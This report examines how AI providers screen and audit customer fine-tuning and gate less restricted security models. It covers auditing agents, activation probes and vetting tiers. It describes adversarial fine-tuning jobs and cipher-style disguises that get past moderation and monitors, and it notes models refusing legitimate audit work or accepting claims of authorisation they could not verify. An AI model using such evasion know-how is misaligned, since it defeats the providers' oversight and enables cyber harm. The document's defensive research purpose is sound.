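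In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that GPT-4.1 mini failed the post-training test after training on data that had passed before, with the same settings and the same random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices). The examples paired data-analysis questions with step-by-step plans. Someone replied in the thread that OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again", and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

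The reply suggests a fault on OpenAI's side but doesn't explain it. A threshold test can also give different results by chance. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives bad answers 4% of the time, and OpenAI tests it on 100 examples and blocks it if more than 5 answers are bad. The model's true rate is within the limit, but it would still fail about 21% of the time because some batches contain more bad answers than others. With 13 categories, there are 13 chances for this to happen. More test examples would make the result more consistent but would take more computing. One customer's report isn't enough to tell whether chance played any part.

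### Which models, and for whom

The choice of models probably limited the cybersecurity risk more than either check did. OpenAI's public service has never included a GPT-5 model, so a customer who got a file of attack techniques past the screening would end up with a modified GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, which is much less worrying than a modified GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI also required organisations to verify their identity to use reinforcement fine-tuning. This makes it harder for a customer to return under another name after OpenAI has closed its account, but it doesn't reveal what a customer intends to do with the model.

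In *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, Microsoft (2026) announced on 30 May that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 on Foundry, the platform where Azure customers use and tune models, was moving from preview to "gated" general availability. Customers now get the support and service guarantees of a finished product, but Microsoft has to approve them first. Microsoft's current guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, lists only o4-mini and GPT-5, and describes access to GPT-5 as "by invitation only". Interested customers must contact their account team. Microsoft doesn't explain in either document how it chooses customers, so it's unclear whether the approval is a safety measure, a way to ration computing capacity, or both.

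Microsoft had earlier run a private preview in which customers could train reasoning models to use the customers' own tools, with rewards based on the outcome. This kind of training is closer to real security work than teaching a model a house format for reports, because finding and confirming a flaw usually takes many steps with several tools. Restricting who may do this kind of training also seems easiest to justify, because screening the training file can't reveal what the tools will do once the model has learned to use them.

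Even so, GPT-5 is no longer a frontier model. OpenAI released it in August 2025 and is scheduled to remove it from its own service on 11 December 2026.

### The closure

OpenAI told customers on 7 May 2026 that it was winding the service down. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retiring products, the service closes first to new customers, then to lapsed customers, and finally to everyone. Two rounds of model retirements overlap with the closure, and a fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI shuts down the model it is built on.

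| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't create jobs |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't create jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and their fine-tuned versions |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can create new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled shutdown of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their fine-tuned versions |

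In mid-November 2026 OpenAI still gave 6 January as the final date and listed job creation as "Restricted access". On that timetable, active customers can start new jobs throughout December. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini remain for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's list of coming shutdowns no longer included o4-mini, the only model for reinforcement fine-tuning, so reinforcement fine-tuning has presumably ended already.

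In May, customers knew that new training would end in January, but GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date, and OpenAI had promised to keep fine-tuned models running until it deprecated their base models. One developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* expected six months' notice of a shutdown. On 14 October, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, so a customer who trains a model on the last possible day will have it for little more than a week. OpenAI's policy sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and three months for specialised variants. OpenAI doesn't explain which rule it applied to GPT-4.1.

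The wording of the May promise also caused some confusion. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" from the day it announces the retirement, so a customer who read the promise literally might have expected to lose fine-tuned models in October. In practice, fine-tuned models run until the shutdown date, as other forum members explained in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*.

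OpenAI says it is closing the service because customers need fine-tuning less than they used to. In an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 "are much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same passage, which doesn't mention safety.

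The explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI recommends supervised fine-tuning for four purposes: classification, nuanced translation, producing a specific format, and correcting failures to follow instructions. A model that follows instructions and formats better doesn't need fine-tuning for the last two. The invented security company could probably get its house format from GPT-5.5 with a careful prompt and a few sample reports.

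It doesn't cover every customer. One, who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters, found that prompts and document search weren't enough to keep a personality consistent. Another doubted that general models would ever be accurate enough for specialist professions. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant quoted by Sawers, thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both sellers and buyers. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, thinks a few companies with their own machine-learning teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts and tools around the models.

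Low demand also doesn't explain why Microsoft kept investing in the same product. In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers and said that nobody else would offer it from April. In April, it made o4-mini training available from more than 13 Azure regions at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026). The GPT-5 announcement came three weeks after OpenAI's closure notice. But Microsoft spoke of "hundreds of customers" for the two GPT-4o models, which isn't many for products of that size. Both companies could be right about demand if the remaining customers are few, large and already on Azure.

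Developers on OpenAI's forum offered other guesses. One in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* thought OpenAI might want to save money, and another suspected a shortage of computing capacity. Any claim that OpenAI closed the service because customers might train its models for attacks is also speculation.

Because of the closure, OpenAI will have no new customer files to screen on its own platform after 6 January, and no newly tuned models to test there. The announcement covers only self-serve fine-tuning, so OpenAI could still make private arrangements with individual companies. Without such an arrangement, a security company that wants a customised OpenAI model can apply to Microsoft to fine-tune GPT-5, or to OpenAI for one of the security variants that OpenAI trains itself. If neither accepts the company, it can tune an open-weight model, where nobody checks the training file.

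## An experiment in detecting harmful fine-tuning jobs

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight harmful jobs made to look harmless on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight got past its screening and post-training test. Checking each training example separately can miss such attacks, because examples that are harmless on their own can together teach a model something harmful. The researchers therefore built an AI agent that examines a finished job as a whole before the customer can use the model.

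They also ran the eight files through OpenAI's Moderation API. It flagged nothing in most of them, but it flagged about 11% of HelpSteer, a harmless public collection of prompts and answers. One flagged example was a passage reflecting on death. Customers who complained on OpenAI's forum about rejected files may have run into the same kind of error.

### How an audit works

The agent is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, running in a program that lets it use tools over many steps. The researchers gave it instructions but no extra training. It has access to the training file, the original model and the tuned model, and it can use up to six tools:

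- open a single training example
- get a summary of the whole file, which a smaller model writes from chunks of 100 examples
- put the same question to both models and compare the answers
- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, the same set that Qi and colleagues used
- run that test with the instructions and wording adapted to what the training file contains
- write and run Python code

The agent usually starts an audit by reading a few examples from the training file. It works out what the training might be for and puts matching questions to both the original model and the tuned one. If the original refuses and the tuned model complies, the training is the likely cause. For one of the harmful jobs, the tuned model gave harmful answers to 0.67% of the standard requests, but to 31% after the agent adapted the requests to the training file. A fixed test such as OpenAI's 13 categories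 would measure only the first figure.

At the end, the agent writes a report with its evidence and a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent's instructions define 0 to 2 as minimal risk, 5 or 6 as some concerning answers in specific contexts, and 9 or 10 as severe and systematic failures. The provider chooses a cut-off and holds back any job that scores at or above it.

Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, was unsuitable as the auditor because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material.

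### Results

The researchers compared the eight harmful jobs with five harmless ones, which used HelpSteer, the Alpaca instructions, data linking proteins to diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and examples for a course on secure programming. They ran more than 1,400 audits across different sets of tools. With the full set, the agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones. At a cut-off of 9, it flagged the job in 90 of the 160 harmful-job audits (56.2%), with a false positive rate of 1%.

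The table shows how much the agent detected with different tools, at cut-offs that allow 1% and 5% false positives.

| Tools | Detected at 1% | Detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questions and standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, questions and summary | 43.7% | 51.1% |
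| File, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, questions, adapted test and summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same four plus Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training file is the most useful single source. Without it, the agent has to guess what to ask the models, and it detects almost nothing by questioning them. A provider that checks the finished model without using the file therefore loses much of what makes this agent effective. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that providers may still find checking the finished model more practical, because customers' data are often opaque to them.

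The two sets of tools in the last two rows perform almost equally at 5% false positives, but at 1% the detection rate is 56.2% with Python and 4.2% without it. A 1% rate allows only one false positive among the 100 harmless audits, and the scores are whole numbers. If two or three harmless audits score 9 instead of 8, the provider has to move the cut-off to 10 and loses nearly all its detections. The gap at 1% may therefore be due more to the scores of a few harmless audits than to Python.

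The 1% is also uncertain, because it comes from one audit in 100, and those audits cover only five harmless models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) used a larger sample to test a different detector, which looks for biased answers on particular tasks. The detector wrongly flagged one or two of 48 clean models in each of three runs, about 3% on average. Three of the four errors came from one model that used the word "record" in nearly every answer after training on a task that called for it.

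In a second experiment, Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit the same job and gave their reports to an eleventh, which investigated further and set the final score. Using only the file and questions, the eleven agents detected 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single audit with these two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, so eleven agents would probably cost about a tenth as much as the average fine-tuning job, which cost $120.

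All eight kinds of harmful job were detectable at least some of the time, but those whose files contained few clues were the hardest to detect. The researchers published one sample report for each model. In these reports, six of the harmful jobs scored 9, and the other two scored 8 and 6, low enough that both would have been let through. The harmless jobs scored 2, 3, 4, 6 and 6.

Some of the high scores for harmless jobs reflected real safety problems in the models. In one audit, the protein model analysed a sequence's potential as a weapon when the original model refused to. The Kashmiri model answered requests about bombs in Kashmiri instead of refusing, though the answers were mostly gibberish. As in the earlier experiments, a customer with no bad intentions can end up with a model that a provider might not want to release. The study counts a flag on such a model as an error, which makes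 sense for catching attackers but less so for keeping unsafe models out of use.

Egler and colleagues don't consider the agent ready for production, because attackers would still often get past it. Their attempts to distract it with misleading training examples failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 jobs

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 20 of them are harmful. Both numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI and Microsoft don't publish such figures. At the study's rates, the agent would catch 56.2% of the harmful jobs, or about 11, and miss about 9. It would also flag 1% of the 9,980 harmless jobs, or about 100, so only about one in ten of its flags would be correct.

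In general, if h of N jobs are harmful, d is the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

d·h / (d·h + f·(N − h)).

The result depends heavily on h, which is the number a provider is least likely to know.

| Harmful jobs among 10,000 (illustrative) | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 20 | 11 | 100 | 10% |
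| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 500 | 281 | 95 | 75% |

About 175 of the 10,000 jobs would have to be harmful for half the flags to be correct. With a looser cut-off that allows a 5% false positive rate, the agent would catch 12 of the 20 harmful jobs instead of 11, but would flag about 500 harmless ones.

With only one flag in ten correct, a provider can hardly reject every flagged job automatically, but people could review them. To continue with invented figures, if each review took two hours, the 111 flags would take 222 hours. If the reviewers confirmed 10 of the 11 harmful jobs and cleared 95 of the 100 harmless ones, the provider would block 15 jobs, 10 of them harmful. Reviewers can also use facts that aren't in the file, such as who the customer is, what it sells, and what it says when someone calls to ask about the job. The agent's report would save them time, since it points to suspicious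 examples and quotes the model's answers.

Good reviewers are scarce, though. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, says that human auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. The post is about research audits, in which people search a model for hidden goals, but reviewing a disguised fine-tuning job takes similar skills.

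Human review of flagged jobs also does not catch the 9 harmful jobs that the agent misses. A customer whose job is rejected might try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection and the provider took no other action, at least one of three attempts would get through 82% of the time. A provider therefore needs to act on the account as well as the job, and identity checks make that more effective.

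### Monitoring the model's internal activity

Another way to catch the missed jobs is to watch the model in use. When a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, on the way to an answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation in the list h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

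score = σ(w · h + b),

where w holds the learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. If the score exceeds a cut-off, the provider can block the request or have someone look at it. Probes cost very little to run, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out, because the model produces the activations anyway.

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) tested a probe on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. They trained it on activations from several harmless and several harmful versions, then tested it on new requests and on versions not used in training. They compared it with three other monitors. The table gives each monitor's lowest and highest accuracy across seven harmless versions and seven harmful ones.

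| Monitor | Harmless versions | Harmful versions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.6–100% | 96.8–100% |
| Tuned model judging its own input | 86.0–99.9% | 87.4–99.9% |
| Separate Claude model | 83.0–99.7% | 45.8–100% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 65.9–99.8% | 0–0.2% |

The probe did best overall, and its accuracy was at least 96.8% even on the three harmful versions it hadn't been trained on. The Moderation API missed nearly every disguised request.

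These percentages aren't comparable with the agent's 56.2%, because the agent judges a whole job once, before release, while the probe judges every request afterwards. The probe therefore has many chances to catch an attacker, who eventually needs the model to answer harmful requests, but also many chances to raise a false alarm. If a customer sent 10,000 harmless requests a day and the probe flagged 0.4% of them (an illustrative rate), that customer alone would trigger 40 false alarms a day.

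All the harmful versions in the study relied on one general type of disguise, and Youstra and colleagues didn't test the probe against attackers who know about it and adapt. The probe worked poorly on disguised requests when they trained it only on undisguised ones, so its accuracy on an unfamiliar type of disguise is unknown. They also found that the signs of a harmful request are spread over at least 100 independent directions in the activations. This makes a signal easy to find, but a single probe reads only one direction and could miss harm that shows up in another.

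A model's internal activity can also help to judge a whole fine-tuning job. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares activations before and after training, filters out changes that mostly reflect writing style, and measures what remains. The method separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly, even when only 1% of the training examples contained harmful medical advice. At Parekh's suggested cut-off, it caught every contaminated model, with a false positive rate below 2.5%. But at a rate of 2.5%, the provider in the earlier example would still get about 250 wrong flags along with 20 correct ones. Parekh also tested the method only on medical data and on models with at most 2 billion weights.

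*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tests a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it learned in training. In tests on nine models produced by disguised harmful fine-tuning jobs, the models' answers revealed the hidden behaviour between 7% and 28% of the time, depending on the model. A single answer will usually miss the behaviour, but a provider can ask many questions and look for descriptions that recur.

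### When the honest data contain malware

Neither Egler and colleagues nor Youstra and colleagues tested an honest customer whose training data contained exploits or malware. The harmless data in Youstra and colleagues' study were general conversations, protein data and exam questions. The closest case was the secure-programming job, which had 6,000 requests for deliberately flawed code, each with a legitimate reason such as a course or security research.

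In the sample report, the agent gave that job a 6. It noted that the model still refused clearly malicious requests but now wrote flawed code, without any warning, when users asked for ordinary programs. The criticism is fair, and the job stayed well below the cut-off of 9. But the job only taught the model to write code with weaknesses. A security company might also want its model to write a program that exploits a weakness, or to explain how a piece of malware avoids detection.

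Such a model would probably score higher, because the agent is instructed to check whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests and, if not, whether its answers are specific enough to cause real harm. The agent's evidence against the company with the 400 malware reports would therefore look much like the evidence against an attacker, and the company would have the same trouble as with OpenAI's post-training test.

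Probes have the same problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* focuses on cyber misuse partly because harmful prompts in that area closely resemble valuable defensive ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Many questions from malware analysts also sound harmful.

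A low average false positive rate can hide this problem. As an invented example, suppose 100 of the 10,000 jobs come from honest security companies, and the agent wrongly flags 30 of them and 1% of the other harmless jobs, or about 99. Security companies would then submit 1% of the jobs but receive nearly a quarter of the false flags, while the overall false positive rate would rise only from 1% to 1.3%.

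A provider could give the agent verified information about the customer, or set a separate cut-off for security work. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a cut-off chosen on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, and advises probe users to recalibrate and measure false positives on their own data. Doing this for security work would require a collection of honest jobs that contain real exploits and malware, and security companies may be reluctant to share their jobs.

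## What Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune

Anthropic has offered customers much less fine-tuning than OpenAI. Its only standard fine-tuning service covered one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, and ended in 2026. For security work, Anthropic instead gives vetted customers the same model as everyone else but blocks fewer of their requests. Google has a separate Gemini model for security and limits who can use it.

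### Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock

In July 2024 Anthropic began a trial that let customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation. Fine-tuning was available only on Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to models from several developers. According to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), customers had to request access from their AWS account team or through a support ticket. Anthropic didn't explain how AWS would choose among them. The trial ended on 1 November 2024, when fine-tuning the model became generally available.

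AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* describes how customers fine-tuned the model. The customer supplied between 32 and 10,000 examples and chose the training settings. Bedrock then trained a private copy of the model and kept it on AWS's machines. The customer had to buy reserved computing capacity before using the result. AWS set rules for the format and length of the examples but described no screening of their content and no test of the model after training, though it may have run checks that it didn't describe.

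Anthropic said in its announcement that its "fine-tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". It didn't describe the technique, define "low risk" or report a safety test. The only results it gave were about usefulness. After fine-tuning, Haiku classified internet comments with 99.6% accuracy, up from 81.5%, and used 85% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per query.

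Anthropic's promise needed testing because Qi and colleagues had shown nine months earlier that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Anthropic could have tested Haiku on a list of harmful requests like theirs before and after fine-tuning. Its claim may still have been true, since some defences in the earlier experiments worked well on some models. But customers had no figures to judge it by, and the minimum of 32 training examples did not protect against misuse, because 10 harmful examples had been enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

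Anthropic trained the comment classifier to recognise insults, threats and explicit content, which is close to the job that an OpenAI customer found "effectively impossible" because of data screening. But Anthropic ran this job itself, so its success doesn't show that a customer could have done the same.

Anthropic also promised that training data would stay within the customer's AWS environment. This suggests that Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the files, so AWS would have had to do any screening.

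### The end of the service

AWS stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs for a model once it classes the model as "Legacy", the stage before retirement. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists Claude 3 Haiku as Legacy from 10 March 2026 in Oregon, the only region where customers could fine-tune it. Customers could still use their existing tuned versions after that date, but AWS retired the model there on 10 September. Requests to a retired model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. A few other regions kept the untuned model until November.

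No later Claude model seems to have taken its place. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists 15 models, and Claude 3 Haiku is the only Claude among them. The list doesn't include Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic launched in October 2025. Private fine-tuning projects are still possible. AWS specialists were helping customers fine-tune Claude models in early 2024, before the public service existed.

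AWS gives no safety reason for retiring Claude 3 Haiku. All seven Meta models on the same list, whose weights Meta publishes, have also reached Legacy status or been removed, so Haiku's retirement looks like the routine removal of an old model. Routine removal doesn't explain why Anthropic offered no successor for fine-tuning.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, commits the company to testing its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 applies the policy to its most capable model at the time. The card's summary and introduction explain what vetted users can get, but don't mention customer fine-tuning.

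Some of the testing is still relevant to fine-tuning. During development Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, and outside testers may examine versions with and without the training that makes a model harmless. These tests give some idea of what a customer could do after fine-tuning away the model's refusals, but they don't measure how much data or money that would take.

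### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, but classifiers block some of its work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic relaxes some of these blocks in Mythos, which it offers directly only to vetted users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. When the classifiers block a security request to Fable 5.2, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

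OpenAI trains separate variants for vetted security users. Anthropic can lift its blocks for a customer without any training, and can restore them if it withdraws approval. It can also relax cybersecurity safeguards without changing those on biological weapons. That would be hard to do by fine-tuning if refusals of different kinds of harm share much of the same mechanism, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest.

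Besides the classifiers, Mythos still has the refusals it learned in training, and Anthropic warns approved users that either may interrupt permitted work. The refusals also have weaknesses. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, so someone has to establish whether a user is authorised before the conversation starts.

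Anthropic measured how much the blocks affect Opus 5.5's performance on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. The model made five attempts at each of 10 challenges. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results for ordinary users and for two levels of vetted access.

| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
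|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The completion rate rose from 0% to 68% with no change to the model. Defense Access isn't meant for attack operations, so its 46 blocks don't show that it fails defenders. But the test includes no malware analysis or other routine defensive work, where wrong blocks would do the most damage. The test also doesn't show how well the classifiers would work against someone who hid the purpose of a request.

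Anthropic admits that it blocks some harmless work. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyber operations, though it lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. With Fable 5.2, security blocks fell by about 60% in early testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop is welcome, but it doesn't show what share of harmless requests are still blocked.

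### Who gets the less restricted Claude

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two programmes for security users. Project Glasswing let organisations that secure critical software use Mythos, while the original Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, two other families of Claude models. Anthropic combined the programmes on 6 October, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports. The new programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table is based on Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*.

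| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
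| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also attest that they have basic security measures, such as multi-factor authentication. The rules for access keys become stricter on 15 December 2026. A stolen account would give a thief the same relaxed safeguards as its owner, so these measures matter almost as much as the identity check.

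Red Team Access also requires organisations to attest to background checks, control over the devices their testers use, and limits on outgoing network traffic. A company's own testing team has to document its security programme, show evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

That confirmation shows whether the owner of the servers agreed to the testing, which was missing from the patch-testing request in the first section. Anthropic gets the confirmation once, for the organisation's work in general, and doesn't describe checking permission for each test. A tester at an approved firm could still attack a stranger's server, although the firm would risk losing its access and Anthropic might notice.

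A testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly listed vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two certified testers. It also needs public information about its services and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months.

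Specialized Access is for teams whose work Anthropic still blocks in the Red Team tier. They must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and list what they can't do with the lower tier. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Some activities remain off limits in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), extortion and mass destruction of data. In an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic said it blocked "prohibited uses", such as developing ransomware, because they have little or no legitimate defensive purpose. It also blocked "high-risk dual uses", such as exploiting vulnerabilities, by default, but defenders could apply for an exception.

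Anthropic can turn down honest, competent organisations too. The October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It doesn't say how it weighs these factors.

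The security company with the 400 malware reports would probably qualify for Defense Access, which covers malware analysis. It would need a second approval, for a "managed service", to write reports for clients. Its staff would have to operate Claude and review the reports, and clients couldn't prompt the model or see its raw output. The company couldn't train Claude on its old reports, so it would have to prompt Claude to follow its house format. It couldn't yet sell a malware assistant that clients query directly, because Anthropic isn't accepting applications for such products.

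Independent researchers can confirm and report vulnerabilities under Defense Access, but individuals can't get Red Team, the tier that covers exploit development.

By default, approved users must also let Anthropic retain data to monitor for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. AWS was once the only company with a standard service for fine-tuning Claude, but only exempt organisations can currently use the programme on its Bedrock platform, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags.

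Any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos without joining the verification programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Customers get some of the model's skill at finding flaws, but the product limits what they can ask the model to do.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber

Google has let cloud customers fine-tune some earlier Gemini models. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* announces two newer models and doesn't mention fine-tuning for either. Gemini 3.8 Flash is for general use. Google says it limits Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to trusted defenders because the model has looser safeguards for security work.

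The two models share what Google calls "the same foundational intelligence", but Google doesn't say whether their weights are identical. Google probably made the predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, by fine-tuning. Google DeepMind (2026) described it as built on top of Flash and more effective than the ordinary Flash models at finding and patching vulnerabilities. If Google made the 3.8 version the same way, vetted users get a model with different abilities as well as fewer blocks.

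Google says it prioritized fixing vulnerabilities over offensive skills such as exploiting them. On CWE-Bench, an external test of patching, 3.8 Flash Cyber succeeded on the first attempt in 47.2% of cases, against 47.8% for a leading, more expensive model. Google's Chrome security team reported that the model produced 2.6 times as many correct patches as the best commercial models. A model that is better at repair than at attack would be less dangerous if misused, although an ability to find flaws would still help attackers, because finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it. The announcement includes no exploitation score, so it doesn't show how much better 3.8 Flash Cyber is at repair than at attack.

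Google provides access through the Fairwind Program, which it launched on 2 September 2026 with more than 650 partners. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) lists three groups that get priority: governments and their cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose software many others depend on. Flynn, a vice president for security and privacy, argues that early access gives defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers can exploit the same capabilities. This argument supports delaying wider access more than restricting it permanently, and Google plans to expand access.

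Under Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on an organisation's security history and ethical record. Approved partners may simulate authorised attacks, reverse-engineer software and analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research. They may give access only to their own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and must track employees' use. They can't share or resell access.

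Google is less open than Anthropic about how it selects applicants. It had published no selection criteria when it announced the 3.5 version in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). It has since named the priority groups and the checks, but it doesn't list the documents an applicant needs or set a target for decisions. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google describes no route for individual researchers. Cloud customers outside the programme can still use CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code, with publicly available models.

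### Changing the weights or relaxing the safeguards

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Can customers change the weights? | Formerly, for Claude 3 Haiku; apparently no current model | For some earlier Gemini models; Google doesn't mention it for 3.8 Flash or 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| Can vetted customers have safeguards relaxed? | Yes, in three tiers | Yes, by using 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| Stated reason for limiting the less restricted version | To prevent misuse in high-risk fields | To prevent misuse and give defenders a head start |

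Both companies explain why they restrict their less guarded models, but neither says in these documents why it doesn't offer customer fine-tuning for its newest models, so any answer is an inference. The reason may be low demand, which OpenAI cited when it closed its own service.

Anthropic may also have a technical reason. The separation between Fable and Mythos depends on classifiers that identify the subject of a request and its answer. Youstra and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can teach a model to communicate in a disguised form that a separate monitoring model may not recognise. A customer who could fine-tune Fable might get past the blocks in a similar way without applying for Mythos. Probes were much better at detecting this in those experiments, so the problem may be solvable, but Anthropic would have to test them on each kind of fine-tuning it allowed.

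Anthropic does state a related concern about distillation, or training another model on Claude's answers. It says distillation can reproduce Claude's capabilities without its safeguards, and reports that the techniques now in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Distillation changes the weights of someone else's model, so this concern doesn't explain the lack of fine-tuning. But with either distillation or fine-tuning, Anthropic would lose some control over how a model with Claude's skills responds.

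Relaxed safeguards help many security teams more than fine-tuning would, because their main problem is that the model refuses requests or a classifier interrupts it. Relaxed safeguards are less useful to a company whose advantage lies in its own data, such as years of confidential incident reports. The company can put some of that data in a prompt, but there is no published way to fine-tune either Mythos or 3.8 Flash Cyber on all of it.

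## OpenAI's own security variants and the vetting of their users

Since April 2026, OpenAI has been fine-tuning versions of its models that refuse less security work, and it offers them only to users it has vetted. Customers take no part in the training, so OpenAI has no training files from them to screen and must assess the customers themselves.

### From a pilot programme to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI began vetting users slightly before it released its security variants. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that was its best at security work at the time. Classifiers monitored requests for signs of an attack, and OpenAI warned that they might interfere with legitimate work while it adjusted them. Teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI reasoned that many models with similar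 skills, some open-weight, would soon be widely available, so its own models should strengthen defenders from the start.

The first variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, followed in April. According to gu-log's anonymous blog post *GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026), OpenAI reserved the model for the highest of several verification tiers. OpenAI has since replaced it several times.

| Date (2026) | Variant | Main change | First users |
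|---|---|---|---|
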